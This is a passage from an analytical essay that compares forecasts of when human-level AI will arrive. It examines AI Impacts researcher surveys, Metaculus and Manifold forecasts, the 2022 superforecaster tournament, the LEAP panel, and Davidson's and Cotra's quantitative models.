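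That matters a great deal because the date for "every" occupation is the date for the slowest one. Suppose ten occupations each have an independent 93% chance of being automatable by 2050. The chance that all ten are automatable by then is 0.93 to the tenth power, or about 48%. A respondent who thinks of a typical occupation will be inclined to answer 93%, while one who works through the whole list will answer about 48%. Real occupations are not independent, which narrows this gap, but there are far more than ten of them, which widens it.

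If this is the main cause, the later date deserves more weight than it usually gets, because the respondents who gave it had been made to think about specifics. I would give it only a little more weight, though, because dwelling on the hardest job can also lead someone to overestimate its difficulty, and some respondents may have had actual adoption in mind, as Convergence Analysis suspects.

Researchers' views about what follows HLMI make the FAOL date harder to defend. In 2016 Grace and colleagues also asked how likely it was that technological progress would speed up dramatically after HLMI. The median answer was 20% within two years and 80% within thirty. Combined with the forecast dates, these answers imply that machines will beat people at every task in 2061, technological progress will very probably have sped up dramatically by 2091, and some human occupation will not be automatable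 until 2138. The blogger Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asks whether respondents expect society to have such machines and then hold off using them for several generations. He suspects that they are choosing not to think very hard about the question.

Adamczewski found that the HLMI results have circulated far more widely than the FAOL results, and he argues that publishing the two separately left room for selective reading. He combines them into one estimate. On the rough figures above, an equal-weight average of the two for 2047 would be about 35%, compared with the usual headline figure of 50%.

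### Asking for a year or asking for a probability

The choice between fixed years and fixed probabilities, described earlier for the 2016 survey, has a smaller effect, around 20 years. Respondents who were given probabilities and named years put a 50% chance of HLMI 40 years away. Those who were given years and named probabilities were not asked when the chance would reach 50%, but a gamma curve fitted to their three median answers reaches it after about 60 years.

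A plausible reason is that each wording nudges respondents toward certain answers. Asking "in what year will the chance be 90%?" assumes that such a year exists, and a respondent who doubts it must still name one. If the question is instead how likely HLMI is within ten years, a small number feels like the cautious answer. The respondent can give small numbers for longer periods too, without having to consider what they imply about the arrival date.

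Curve fitting also makes the very late dates fragile. Respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years did not have to look more than about 50 years ahead, so a date such as 2164 depends heavily on the shape of the curve beyond their last answer. This may be why the FAOL date moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022 while the HLMI date moved two years earlier. It is hard to think of any discovery about AI in those years that should have had both effects.

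Someone with a worked-out forecast would give about the same answer however the question was put. Differences of 20 to 100 years between versions of the question suggest that many respondents had no such forecast and made up an answer on the spot. Most AI researchers work on problems that will take months, and their jobs don't require an opinion about 2060. The Cybernews poll also shows signs of unconsidered answers. Playtech reports that 52.4% of respondents thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, although 66% thought that it already existed or would within five years, so at least 19 of the 103 must have held both views. In the same poll, 5.9% said that superintelligence already existed.

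AI Impacts has asked AI researchers nearly the same questions three times since 2022, and the forecast dates for both HLMI and FAOL have moved earlier each time. Even if respondents make up their answers on the spot, changes in those answers can still be informative. I would trust the direction of the change much more than either of the latest dates.

### Who replies, and what they know

Nine out of ten people invited to the latest survey did not answer it, so how well the results represent everyone invited depends largely on whether nonrespondents hold different views from respondents. For example, if nonrespondents would have given HLMI a 40% chance of arriving by 2042 on average, compared with the respondents' 50%, the average for everyone invited would be 41%.

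To address possible response bias, AI Impacts kept the subject out of its 2016 survey invitations. For the 2023 round, it compared response rates across groups of researchers and found most of them similar. Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, answers the common objections in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She thinks misunderstandings have made the method look less robust than it is, and she partly blames her own group's terse account of the 2022 round.

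Comparisons of this kind can detect a shortage of senior researchers, for example, but not a shortage of people with a particular opinion. In at least one known case, a researcher stayed out of a survey because of his opinion of it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the 2023 survey after reading the questions, because many of them seemed to him to take an AI doomer's perspective. He objected to the questions about extinction, but by declining he also left the survey without his date for HLMI. If many others did the same, the respondents would include too many people who take very advanced AI seriously, and the dates would probably be too early. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* raises a related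 worry, that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. The absence of the missing company researchers would push the dates later. Nobody has measured either effect, so they may not cancel out.

Respondents disagree widely, and a single combined date hides this. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median year for an even chance was 2040, but the mean was 2081 because some people named years centuries away. About one respondent in six said the probability would never reach 90%. Earlier charts of the AI Impacts results showed the spread by drawing a few randomly chosen individual curves. Adamczewski instead shades the range that contains the middle half of respondents, which shows how much even fairly typical opinions differ. He could do this because AI Impacts publishes the anonymised answers as well as the averages.

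The remaining objection is that knowing how to build AI is different from knowing how to predict it. A weather forecaster learns within a day whether she was right and can adjust. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that AI researchers have never had that feedback about AGI, so there is no way to tell which researchers' probabilities are well calibrated. Their forecasts for individual tasks can be checked, and AI could do several of those tasks years before the predicted date.

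AI Impacts largely concedes this. *Thousands of AI Authors* acknowledges that subject experts often forecast poorly and that its participants are not known to have unusual forecasting skill. It defends the surveys on the grounds that society has to act on somebody's guesses about AI, and these at least come from people who understand the technology. This is a fair reason to run the surveys, but it gives much less support to the common practice of quoting 2047 or 2042 as the experts' prediction without mentioning the respondents who gave a date more than fifty years later when asked about occupations.

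## Forecasting platforms, superforecasters and expert panels

AI researchers know the technology but have no record as forecasters. Forecasting platforms and superforecaster panels rely instead on people who have practised forecasting elections, wars and prices, and who often have no special knowledge of AI. The latest median dates from these platforms and panels range from 2027 to 2050, and much of that range is due to differences in definition.

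### How Metaculus combines forecasts

Anyone with an account can forecast on Metaculus. When a question asks for a date, each user draws a probability curve over the coming years and can redraw it at any time. The site averages everyone's latest curves, much as AI Impacts does with its respondents, so a minority with very early or very late dates shifts the result in the same way. The site displays the median of the averaged curve, along with a range that contains the middle half of the probability.

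Metaculus gives more weight to recent forecasts. It ranks all forecasts from oldest to newest and gives the *n*th a weight proportional to e^√*n*. With 1,800 forecasters, about as many as its main AGI questions have, the newest 57 or so forecasts carry as much weight as all the others combined. This stops people who forecast once in 2021 and never returned from keeping the median date unchanged. It also lets a few dozen users move the date a long way, and the displayed median doesn't show whether they are existing forecasters who changed their minds or newcomers who already held different views.

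### Two questions and their small print

Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020), the older of the two main questions, has been open since January 2020. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) followed that August and has stricter criteria. Each question has four criteria, and those for weak AGI come from an early version of the page, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*. Manifold, a play-money betting site, has a copy of the second question, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, with the same criteria.

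| Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|
| Reliably passes a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a contest for chatbots | Reliably passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which people can send text, images and audio, and the judges try to expose the machine |
| Scores at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can tell what an ambiguous pronoun refers to | Scores at least 75% on every subject, and 90% on average, in a large question-and-answer test of academic and professional knowledge |
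| Reaches the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data | Solves at least 90% of interview-level programming problems in the APPS benchmark at the first attempt |
| Learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explores all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play | Assembles a detailed model car, or something equivalent, from human-readable instructions when given suitable robotic hardware |

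In both cases, a single unified system must do all the tasks. It must be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for example, which rules out a bundle of specialised programs. The weak-AGI question resolves when someone demonstrates such a system or its developers credibly state that they have one. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts vote. The official date is the day the system and its abilities first became public, so the question can resolve to a date that has already passed.

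### Both medians since 2022

The earliest readings below come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. The second row comes from an account of a 2022 forecasting tournament by Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*

| Date of reading | Weakly general AI | First general AI system | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a year before the 2023 reading | October 2042 | Mid-2057 | The Decoder |
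| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | Hadshar |
| 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | The Decoder |
| Early 2025 | – | April 2030 | Metaculus |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | July 2032 | Metaculus, Metaculus |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | Metaculus |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 | Metaculus |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | Metaculus |

The forecast dates moved 17 and 26 years earlier within about a year, mostly before ChatGPT came out. After that, the weak-AGI date began to move later. The forecast on Anthony's question was October 2027 at the end of October 2025 and August 2028 the following July, sixteen months later than the date forecast in August 2025. AI systems improved a great deal over the same period, so the forecasters seem to have ignored the news.

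The passage of time alone can explain a later median forecast. In August 2025 Metaculus users gave weak AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 9 January 2026 and a 50% chance by 19 April 2027. Linear interpolation between those points gives about a 36% chance of arrival before 26 July 2026, when the question was still open. A forecaster who had learnt nothing else would rule out the earlier dates and scale up the remaining 64% to total 100%. Her new median would be the date by which the original forecast gave a 68% chance of arrival (36% plus half of 64%). The original forecast reached 75% in June 2030, so interpolating again puts that date at about July 2029.

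By this calculation, eleven months without a result should have moved the median more than two years later, but it moved only sixteen months. Forecasters probably responded to the progress they saw, but the passing of the earliest dates had a larger effect. The calculation somewhat overstates that effect, because the question can resolve to a past date, so forecasters can never fully rule out past dates.

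The criteria, which were reasonable in 2020 but are now outdated, may also have made the forecast date later. The Loebner contest has lapsed, few laboratories have reason to care about *Montezuma's Revenge*, and a model trained on much of the web has almost certainly seen more than ten SAT papers. A company could have a system that far exceeds what the question was meant to capture and never run the test. Forecasters who realized this would have moved their dates later without changing their view of AI. Turnover among forecasters is another possible explanation. The question gained more than 100 forecasters between August 2025 and October 2026, and if they were also the most recent to forecast, their forecasts carried most of the weight.

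By 26 October 2026 the drift had reversed, with the weak-AGI median nearly a year earlier than in July and the general-AI median two years earlier. Metaculus' lower quartile for weak AGI was 23 September 2026, a month in the past, so users gave about a one-in-four chance that a qualifying system was already public and awaiting a ruling.

On a companion question about how long after weak AGI the first superintelligence will follow, the median is 28.1 months, and the middle range runs from eight months to almost ten years. Adding 28 months to September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median for the first general AI system. Medians don't strictly add, and only 357 people answered the companion question. Still, either these users expect superintelligence before an AI system can assemble a model car, or the two groups of forecasters disagree.

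### What betting adds

On a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed amount, such as $1, if an event happens. If the price is 30 cents and a trader thinks the chance is 50%, she can expect to profit by buying, and her buying pushes the price up. Unlike in an average, people who are confident enough to stake more have more influence, and those who are often wrong lose money.

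This mechanism fails for distant events because a stake earns nothing while the trader waits. Suppose a contract pays $1 if AGI arrives by 2040 and settles only then, 14 years from now. A trader who thinks the chance is 80% could instead earn 4% a year in safe bonds, which would turn $1 into $1.73. The contract is therefore worth at most 0.80 ÷ 1.73, or 46 cents, to her. A bet against AGI, which she thinks has a 20% chance of paying $1, is worth at most 12 cents, so she will make it only if the AGI contract costs more than 88 cents.

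A trader who firmly believes the probability is 80% therefore has no reason to trade when the price is between 46 and 88 cents. The price could stay at 50 or 85 cents, and nobody who shared her view would correct it. An exchange can narrow this range by paying interest on stakes, but it can do little about a trader who suspects that an extra dollar will be worth very little to her in a world with AGI.

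Manifold avoids the interest problem by using play money, which traders couldn't invest elsewhere, but play money also gives them less reason to be careful. In April 2026 its copy of the general-AI question showed an expected date in 2036, about three years later than the Metaculus median at the time. This is weak evidence of disagreement, because Manifold displays a mean and Metaculus a median. Manifold's better-known AGI clock tracks a different event. According to Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, that market resolves to the year in which an AI passes a high-quality adversarial Turing test. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders give a 76% chance that the first system to meet the general-AI criteria will fall short of what the market's creator would call AGI, though very few people have bet on it.

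### The tournament of 2022

Superforecasters first gave AGI dates with prizes at stake in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran over four months in 2022. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, existential risk in general, or other dangers such as nuclear war. They made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. They could win prizes for written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

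The institute couldn't wait until 2100 to award prizes, so for long-range questions it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what another group of skilled forecasters will answer. If careful people tend towards the truth, the best way to predict their answers is to look for the truth. But the method can't penalise a mistake that everyone shares.

The institute chose Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who co-ran the 2012–13 survey, as the sole judge of its main AGI question. Participants gave the probability that he would affirm that AGI exists. In a separate question, they estimated when an "advanced AI" would pass four tests similar to those on Metaculus, but without the robotics.

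| Group | Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median date of advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% | 2060 |
| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% | 2046 |
| AI experts | 9% | 46% | 87% | 2046 |

Between 27 and 34 superforecasters answered these questions, but only five to nine AI experts did. Bostrom was born in 1973 and would turn 127 in 2100, so those who gave 75% by then were presumably estimating whether AGI would exist, not whether he would be alive to confirm it. The 2030 figure is harder to interpret, because he might well take years to agree that a new system qualifies.

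A follow-up survey gives more reason to doubt these numbers. Between November 2022 and February 2023 the institute asked participants again, without incentives or teamwork. Hadshar reports that the median superforecaster now gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, lower than the 21% for 2050 in the tournament. The lower number is defensible because the new definition required cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour. But the same people gave a 3.8% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070, and a 3% chance by 2100. Those medians are inconsistent, because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. The experts made the same error on a larger scale, giving 16% by 2070 and 10% by 2100.

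Discussion brought the superforecasters closer together on the Bostrom question, where the spread of their answers shrank by 42% during the tournament. The spread among the AI experts roughly tripled, although one stubborn participant could cause that in a group of five. The superforecasters may have converged because good arguments persuaded them, but reciprocal scoring would also reward agreement.

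The tournament closed on 31 October 2022, thirty days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In January 2023 Samotsvety, a team with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments and more interest in AI than most superforecasters, gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. Linear interpolation between the first two figures gives a median of about 2042. Samotsvety defined AGI as a system that can pass an adversarial Turing test against a human from the top 5% who can consult experts.

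The two groups gave similar probabilities for 2100, but their probabilities for 2030 differed by thirty percentage points. ChatGPT's release and the Bostrom rule may each explain part of the gap. A machine could fail Samotsvety's test long after it had transformed the economy, because a judge might still recognize it by some harmless quirk. Both sets of forecasts are now of historical interest, but they show that two groups with excellent general records gave very different near-term probabilities within three months of each other.

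### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a longer-running project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of experts, superforecasters and the general public, which are planned to run for three years, according to the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The experts come from a wide range of backgrounds. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the 277 who answered in the late summer of 2025 comprised 97 research staff at policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry.

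Wave 8, in April and May 2026, was the first to produce AGI dates. It had 205 experts, 52 superforecasters and 601 members of the public. (The institute's comparison of waves 1 and 8 covers 264 experts and superforecasters, seven more than those totals allow, for reasons that are unclear.)

The panel's definition of AGI, given earlier, is strict in two ways. It covers *every* mainly non-physical occupation, so the date depends on the hardest one. It also requires the system to be on sale, so a system that a company keeps for its own research doesn't count. The definition is lenient in one respect, because it fixes the human standard at 2025 performance, which means the standard doesn't rise as professionals get better with AI's help.

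The experts gave an 80% chance of arrival before 2100. If it does arrive by then, their median year is 2050 and their quartiles are 2039 and 2065, so the unconditional chance by 2039 is roughly 20%. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' date for advanced AI was 14 years later than the experts'. On LEAP, it is three years earlier. The superforecasters' estimates have also risen, from a 21% chance by 2050 on the Bostrom question to about 40% by 2047 on a definition that is probably stricter. The two projects surveyed different kinds of experts, so the change in order may be weak evidence about expert opinion, but the rise in the superforecasters' estimates probably reflects a real change in their views.

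LEAP has asked for AGI dates only once, so it can't yet show whether those forecasts have changed. The closest substitute is a repeated question about how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 10 to the rise of humans. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, among people who answered in both waves, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Because these are the same people, a change of sample can't explain the rise, whereas it might explain changes in the AI Impacts series. But about three-quarters stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% raised it by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

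The panel uses a majority vote instead of Bostrom's judgment, which is an improvement, but whether the event counts as having happened still depends on people's agreement. The project lasts three years and will end long before 2047, so unless someone revives the panel, the vote will never take place and nobody will score the answers.

An earlier LEAP question shows how forecasts made under such rules can be misreported. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) objected to how the institute reported a question about what percentage of panelists would describe AI progress as slow, moderate or rapid at the end of 2030. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%, and the institute presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. These are different quantities. If every expert expects 23% of the panel to choose "rapid", they may all be quite sure that most of the panel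 will not. The institute revised its wording after the criticism. Wave 8's AGI question avoids the error because it asks for the probability that more than half will agree.

Two later waves covered other subjects, so the dates the panel gave in spring 2026 are still its latest. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports on wave 9, and its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports on wave 10. The panel's dates and the October Metaculus medians all predate METR's report of 5 November. Zvi writes that many people began reevaluating their timelines after that report.

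LEAP's experts expect AGI about twenty years later than Metaculus forecasters do. Part of the gap comes from the six months between the two forecasts, during which the Metaculus date moved by more than two years. Most of it probably comes from their different definitions of AGI. Metaculus requires an AI to pass four tests that a laboratory could run in a week, which is much easier than doing every office job in the economy, as LEAP requires.

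### Whether the skill carries over

Superforecasters got their name by doing well on questions that resolved within months. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, who found that superforecasters could tell what would and would not happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days. But 2047 is more than 7,000 days away, about 25 times as far ahead as those 300-day forecasts.

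Crowds have a good record too. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. Events happened about as often as the crowds predicted, over periods from hours to years. For example, events given a 30% chance happened about 30% of the time. But the researchers found systematic bias in some of the most consequential areas, and AGI would be highly consequential.

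Some habits of good forecasters, such as checking how often similar things have happened and keeping probabilities consistent, should help over any time horizon. But in the tournament's follow-up survey, when they were no longer paid to be careful, people the organisers had selected for skill gave a higher chance of an event by 2070 than by 2100. This is inconsistent, because anything that happens by 2070 also happens by 2100.

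AI forecasters now match top humans on ordinary questions, but Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier they did significantly worse on conditional ones, of the form "if A happens, how likely is B?" LEAP's date for AGI is a conditional forecast. Humans may not share the AIs' weakness, and the experts Astral Codex Ten consulted thought top superforecasters were still ahead on such questions. Even so, a forecaster who does well on one type of question, whether human or AI, has to be tested again on others.

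The superforecasters' probability doubled in four years, but this does not prove that they were wrong in 2022. A sound forecast of 20% will move towards zero or 100% as evidence comes in, and it can pass through 40% on the way as often as half the time. The direction of their errors on questions that have already resolved is more troubling. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters underestimated the last 18 months of AI progress by more than AI experts did.

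Even accurate short-range forecasts would not settle who is right about when human-level AI will arrive, because they may not test the beliefs that forecasters disagree about. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later were about equally good at predicting 2025 benchmark scores. Epoch AI's explanation is that someone can expect scores to rise as fast as others do but still expect human-level AI later, because they think high scores are weak evidence that AI can do a whole job.

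## Models built on base rates and on computing power

Two researchers at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that wanted AI timelines to guide its grants, tried to calculate a date rather than gather opinions about it as surveys and panels do. Tom Davidson started from how often ambitious research efforts succeed, and Ajeya Cotra from how much computing power it might take to train a sufficiently capable AI. Their inputs are still partly opinion, but a reader can see each one and test how changing it affects the date.

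### Seventy years without AGI

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagines someone who went into isolation when AI research began in 1956 and has since learnt only how much effort has gone into the field and that nobody has built AGI. Davidson asks how likely she should think AGI is by a given year, and defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

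A rule from the eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates the chance that the next attempt at something will succeed. It adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, then takes the fraction of successes. By 2020, AI research had gone 64 years without producing AGI, so the rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the following year and a 20% chance by 2036. Davidson thinks these figures are much too high. Applied in 1956, the rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. The result also depends on the unit of time, since counting in months instead of years raises the ten-year figure to 99%.

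His remedy is to let the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first year, *f*. If *f* is 1/300, the imaginary record contains one success in 300 tries, and each real year of failure adds one more try. After 70 failures, from 1956 to 2026, the chance for the next year is 1/370. The chance of failing every year until 2061 is then

369/370 × 370/371 × … × 403/404 = 369/404,

because each denominator cancels the numerator that follows it. That is about 91%, which leaves 35/404, or about 9%, for success. In general, after *T* years of failure, the chance of success within *n* more years is

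*n* / (1/*f* + *T* + *n* − 1).

With Laplace's *f* of 1/2, the same calculation gives 33% by 2061. The formula Turchin used from Gott, which amounts to *n* / (*T* + *n*) and has no *f*, also gives 33%. The estimate falls to 9% entirely because of the belief that a very ambitious project is unlikely to succeed in any particular year.

Davidson chose *f* by comparing AGI with other research goals and technologies. He listed 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields had reached, which took a median of 75 years. The list leaves out the fields that failed, so he adjusted for that and arrived at 1/300. Well-known mathematical conjectures have had about a 1/170 chance of being solved in a given year, but he doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. He set a ceiling of 1/130 by reasoning that AGI can't be more likely in a given year than transformative technologies in general, which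 are rare. He considers all these arguments fairly weak and prefers a range from 1/1000 to 1/100.

| Chance of success in the first year (*f*) | Chance of AGI by 2061, given none by 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1/50 | 23% |
| 1/100 | 17% |
| 1/300 | 9% |
| 1/1000 | 3% |

Across most of this range, seventy years of failure to build AGI only slightly lower the estimated chance of success per year, though people often cite them as evidence that AGI must be far away. For example, a yearly chance of 1/300 falls only to 1/370. Someone who thought in 1956 that AGI would probably take centuries should hardly be surprised that it didn't arrive in the first seven decades. Davidson concludes that a probability below about 5% for AGI by 2036 has to come mainly from having expected a very long wait at the outset.

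### What counts as a try

So far every calendar year has counted as one try, so 1957, when the field had a handful of researchers, counts as much as 2025. Davidson also uses a unit that reflects effort: one try for every 1% added to the total years that AI researchers have ever worked. He sets *f* so that the two methods agree if the field grows by 4.3% a year, the average for American research as a whole. But the number of peer-reviewed AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year. At that rate, each calendar year contains about two and a half years' worth of ordinary growth. The 70 years of failure become 174, the 35 years to 2061 become 87, and the chance of AGI by 2061 becomes

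87 ÷ (300 + 174 + 87 − 1), or about 16%.

The chance nearly doubles, even though there are now more failures to count against AGI. The increase depends on the field continuing to grow to almost forty times its present size, which is a strong assumption. For 2036, the year Davidson focuses on, the same change raises the chance from 4% to 8%.

In his third version, a try is a 1% increase in the most computing power anyone has used to train a single AI system. He estimated that this maximum grew by nearly 18 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) between 1956 and 2020. Over that period, computing became cheaper by 11 orders of magnitude, and the largest budget rose from a notional $1 to the roughly $4.6 million that OpenAI spent on GPT-3. He expected the maximum to grow by another three to six orders of magnitude by 2036, which would mean many tries in a short period.

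| What counts as a try | Low estimate for 2036 | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |

Part of the increase to 15% also comes from when the calculations start. Davidson gave half the weight in the computing-power version to calculations that start only once computers could plausibly match a brain, and these leave out most of the past failures to build AGI.

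His overall estimate gives 30% weight to each version and 10% to the possibility that AGI can't be built at all. He then reduces the weight of any version under which AGI would likely have arrived by now. The result is an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Plausible alternatives range from 1% to 18% for 2036 and from 5% to 35% for 2100.

The obvious objection is that the result depends heavily on the choice of unit. The same 64 years of history give 4%, 8% or 15% depending on the unit, and they don't show which unit is right. Davidson answers that switching from years to months makes no difference if the forecaster lowers *f* to match. But whether progress depends on time, people or machines is a substantive question about AI research, and his isolated forecaster knows nothing that could answer it. One reader commenting on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a summary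 of the report, called the method useless because AI research never had a distinct first trial to which anyone could attach a probability.

That criticism seems too harsh, because the method gives a reasonable starting point for someone who hasn't looked at any AI systems, which is all Davidson intended. It leaves out evidence about how close AI is to the goal. Davidson lists this as a weakness and notes that some people will consider that evidence the most important. It would be odd to ignore it in 2026, so a 9% chance by 2061 shouldn't be anyone's final forecast.

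### How much computation AI might need

Cotra's 2020 draft report uses evidence about how AI works to estimate when transformative AI will arrive. It considers transformative AI in the form of a single trained model that people could run in many copies. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Forecasting TAI with biological anchors”* explains that she asked how much computation it would take to train such a model with the algorithms of 2020, and when somebody would be able to afford that much.

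Computation is measured in FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model when Cotra was writing, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Nobody had trained a transformative model, so she looked for comparisons in biology, the only process known to have produced general intelligence. Each comparison is called an "anchor".

| Anchor | What Cotra compares training with | Median FLOP | Weight |
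|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation in one human brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a brain-sized network with feedback after seconds or minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Training a brain-sized network with feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
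| Neural network, long horizon | Training a brain-sized network with feedback after weeks to decades | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | The computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

She kept the last 10% for the possibility that every anchor is too low.

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to check. Davidson's report uses an estimate of 10¹⁵ operations a second for the brain, and thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain performs about 10²⁴ operations by adulthood. That is only three or four times the number used to train GPT-3. Cotra's median is 10,000 times higher, because engineers' designs are usually less efficient than nature's and because a much lower figure would imply that existing systems were probably transformative already.

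For the evolution anchor, Ajeya Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ of our ancestors were alive at any one time and that each computed, on average, about as much as a nematode worm.

Cotra puts most of the weight on the three neural-network anchors. These assume a network that does as much computation per second of experience as a brain, and estimate how much experience it needs for training. That depends on the "horizon", roughly how much data it takes to tell whether a small change has made the network better or worse. Predicting the next word gives feedback immediately, while running a company might give it only after months, and the computation needed for training grows in proportion to the horizon. Cotra considered horizons from one second to about thirty years and regarded the choice of horizon as her largest source of uncertainty.

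The medians of Cotra's anchors span 13 orders of magnitude, from the lifetime anchor to the evolution anchor, and each median has a wide range around it. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that her combined distribution spans more than 20 orders of magnitude.

### When somebody could afford it

To estimate how much computation a developer could buy, Cotra assumed that the price of an operation would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen by a factor of a million, and that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025 until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. She also assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years, up to a limit.

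The medium-horizon anchor shows how a date comes out. It requires 3 × 10³⁴ operations with 2020 algorithms.

1. In Cotra's projection for 2025, a dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ operations and the largest training run costs $1 billion. The run therefore performs 4 × 10²⁶ operations.
2. With a halving time of 2.5 years, better algorithms have cut the requirement to a quarter since 2020. The run is worth 1.6 × 10²⁷ of the operations in which the anchor is measured. This is its effective compute.
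3. The requirement is about 19 million times larger, or 24 doublings.
4. Cheaper computing and better algorithms each supply 0.4 doublings a year, and higher spending supplies 0.5. Together they make 1.3 doublings a year, so 24 doublings take about eighteen and a half years, until 2043.

By then the run would cost about $600 billion, more than Cotra's spending limit, which would have reached roughly $400 billion. The last stretch would therefore go more slowly, and the date would be about 2044.

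Cotra repeated this for the whole distribution of requirements. The probability that somebody can afford a transformative model in a given year is the share of the distribution below the amount of computing power that money can buy that year. This probability was about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

The curve rises slowly after the middle of the century because her model limits how long progress continues. According to *Examining evolution as an upper bound for AGI timelines*, algorithms in her model stop improving after about 45 years and computing stops getting cheaper after about 50, after which only economic growth makes larger training runs possible. The evolution anchor reaches 50% only around 2090, while all the others reach it by 2060.

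Cotra's curve estimates the chance that developers can afford the computation by a given year. She thought it was too high as a forecast of the AI itself for the next few years, when developers might have the money but not the data or the regulatory approval. She thought it was too low for the distant future, because researchers would probably have found another way to build the AI by then.

Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* replaces some of the inputs to Cotra's model with superforecasters' answers from a 2022 forecasting tournament, which covered computing prices, spending and algorithms. Hadshar reports that, with Cotra's anchors unchanged, these answers lower the chance of transformative AI by 2050 from about 46% to about 20% and move the median to about 2080. Spending explains much of the difference. The superforecasters expected the most expensive training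 run of 2024 to cost $35 million, whereas Cotra had assumed $1 billion for 2025.

### Why Cotra moved her date to 2040

Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040 in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022). She also raised her probability that it will arrive by 2036 from 15% to 35%.

The most important reason was that she had changed her mind about what AI would have to do. In 2020 she had imagined a system that could do nearly everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of AI research itself. If human researchers are ten years away from building an AI scientist and get AI assistants that make them ten times as fast, they will need only one year. Programming also gives quick feedback and has plenty of training data, so she found the short-horizon anchor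 more plausible than before. She no longer thought that the first transformative systems would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do.

She also found that she had underestimated by a factor of nearly ten how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. On the worked path, correcting this brings the date forward by two and a half years, and switching from the medium to the short horizon brings it forward by another six. Smaller reasons for the earlier date were that deep learning had not stalled and that profitable AI would attract more research money than she had projected.

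So a good part of the ten-year change comes from a lower bar, and at most part of it reflects AI progressing faster than expected. Cotra also acknowledged social pressure. For two years people had constantly told her that her dates were too late and hardly ever that they were too early, although most economists and machine-learning researchers would probably have said they were too early.

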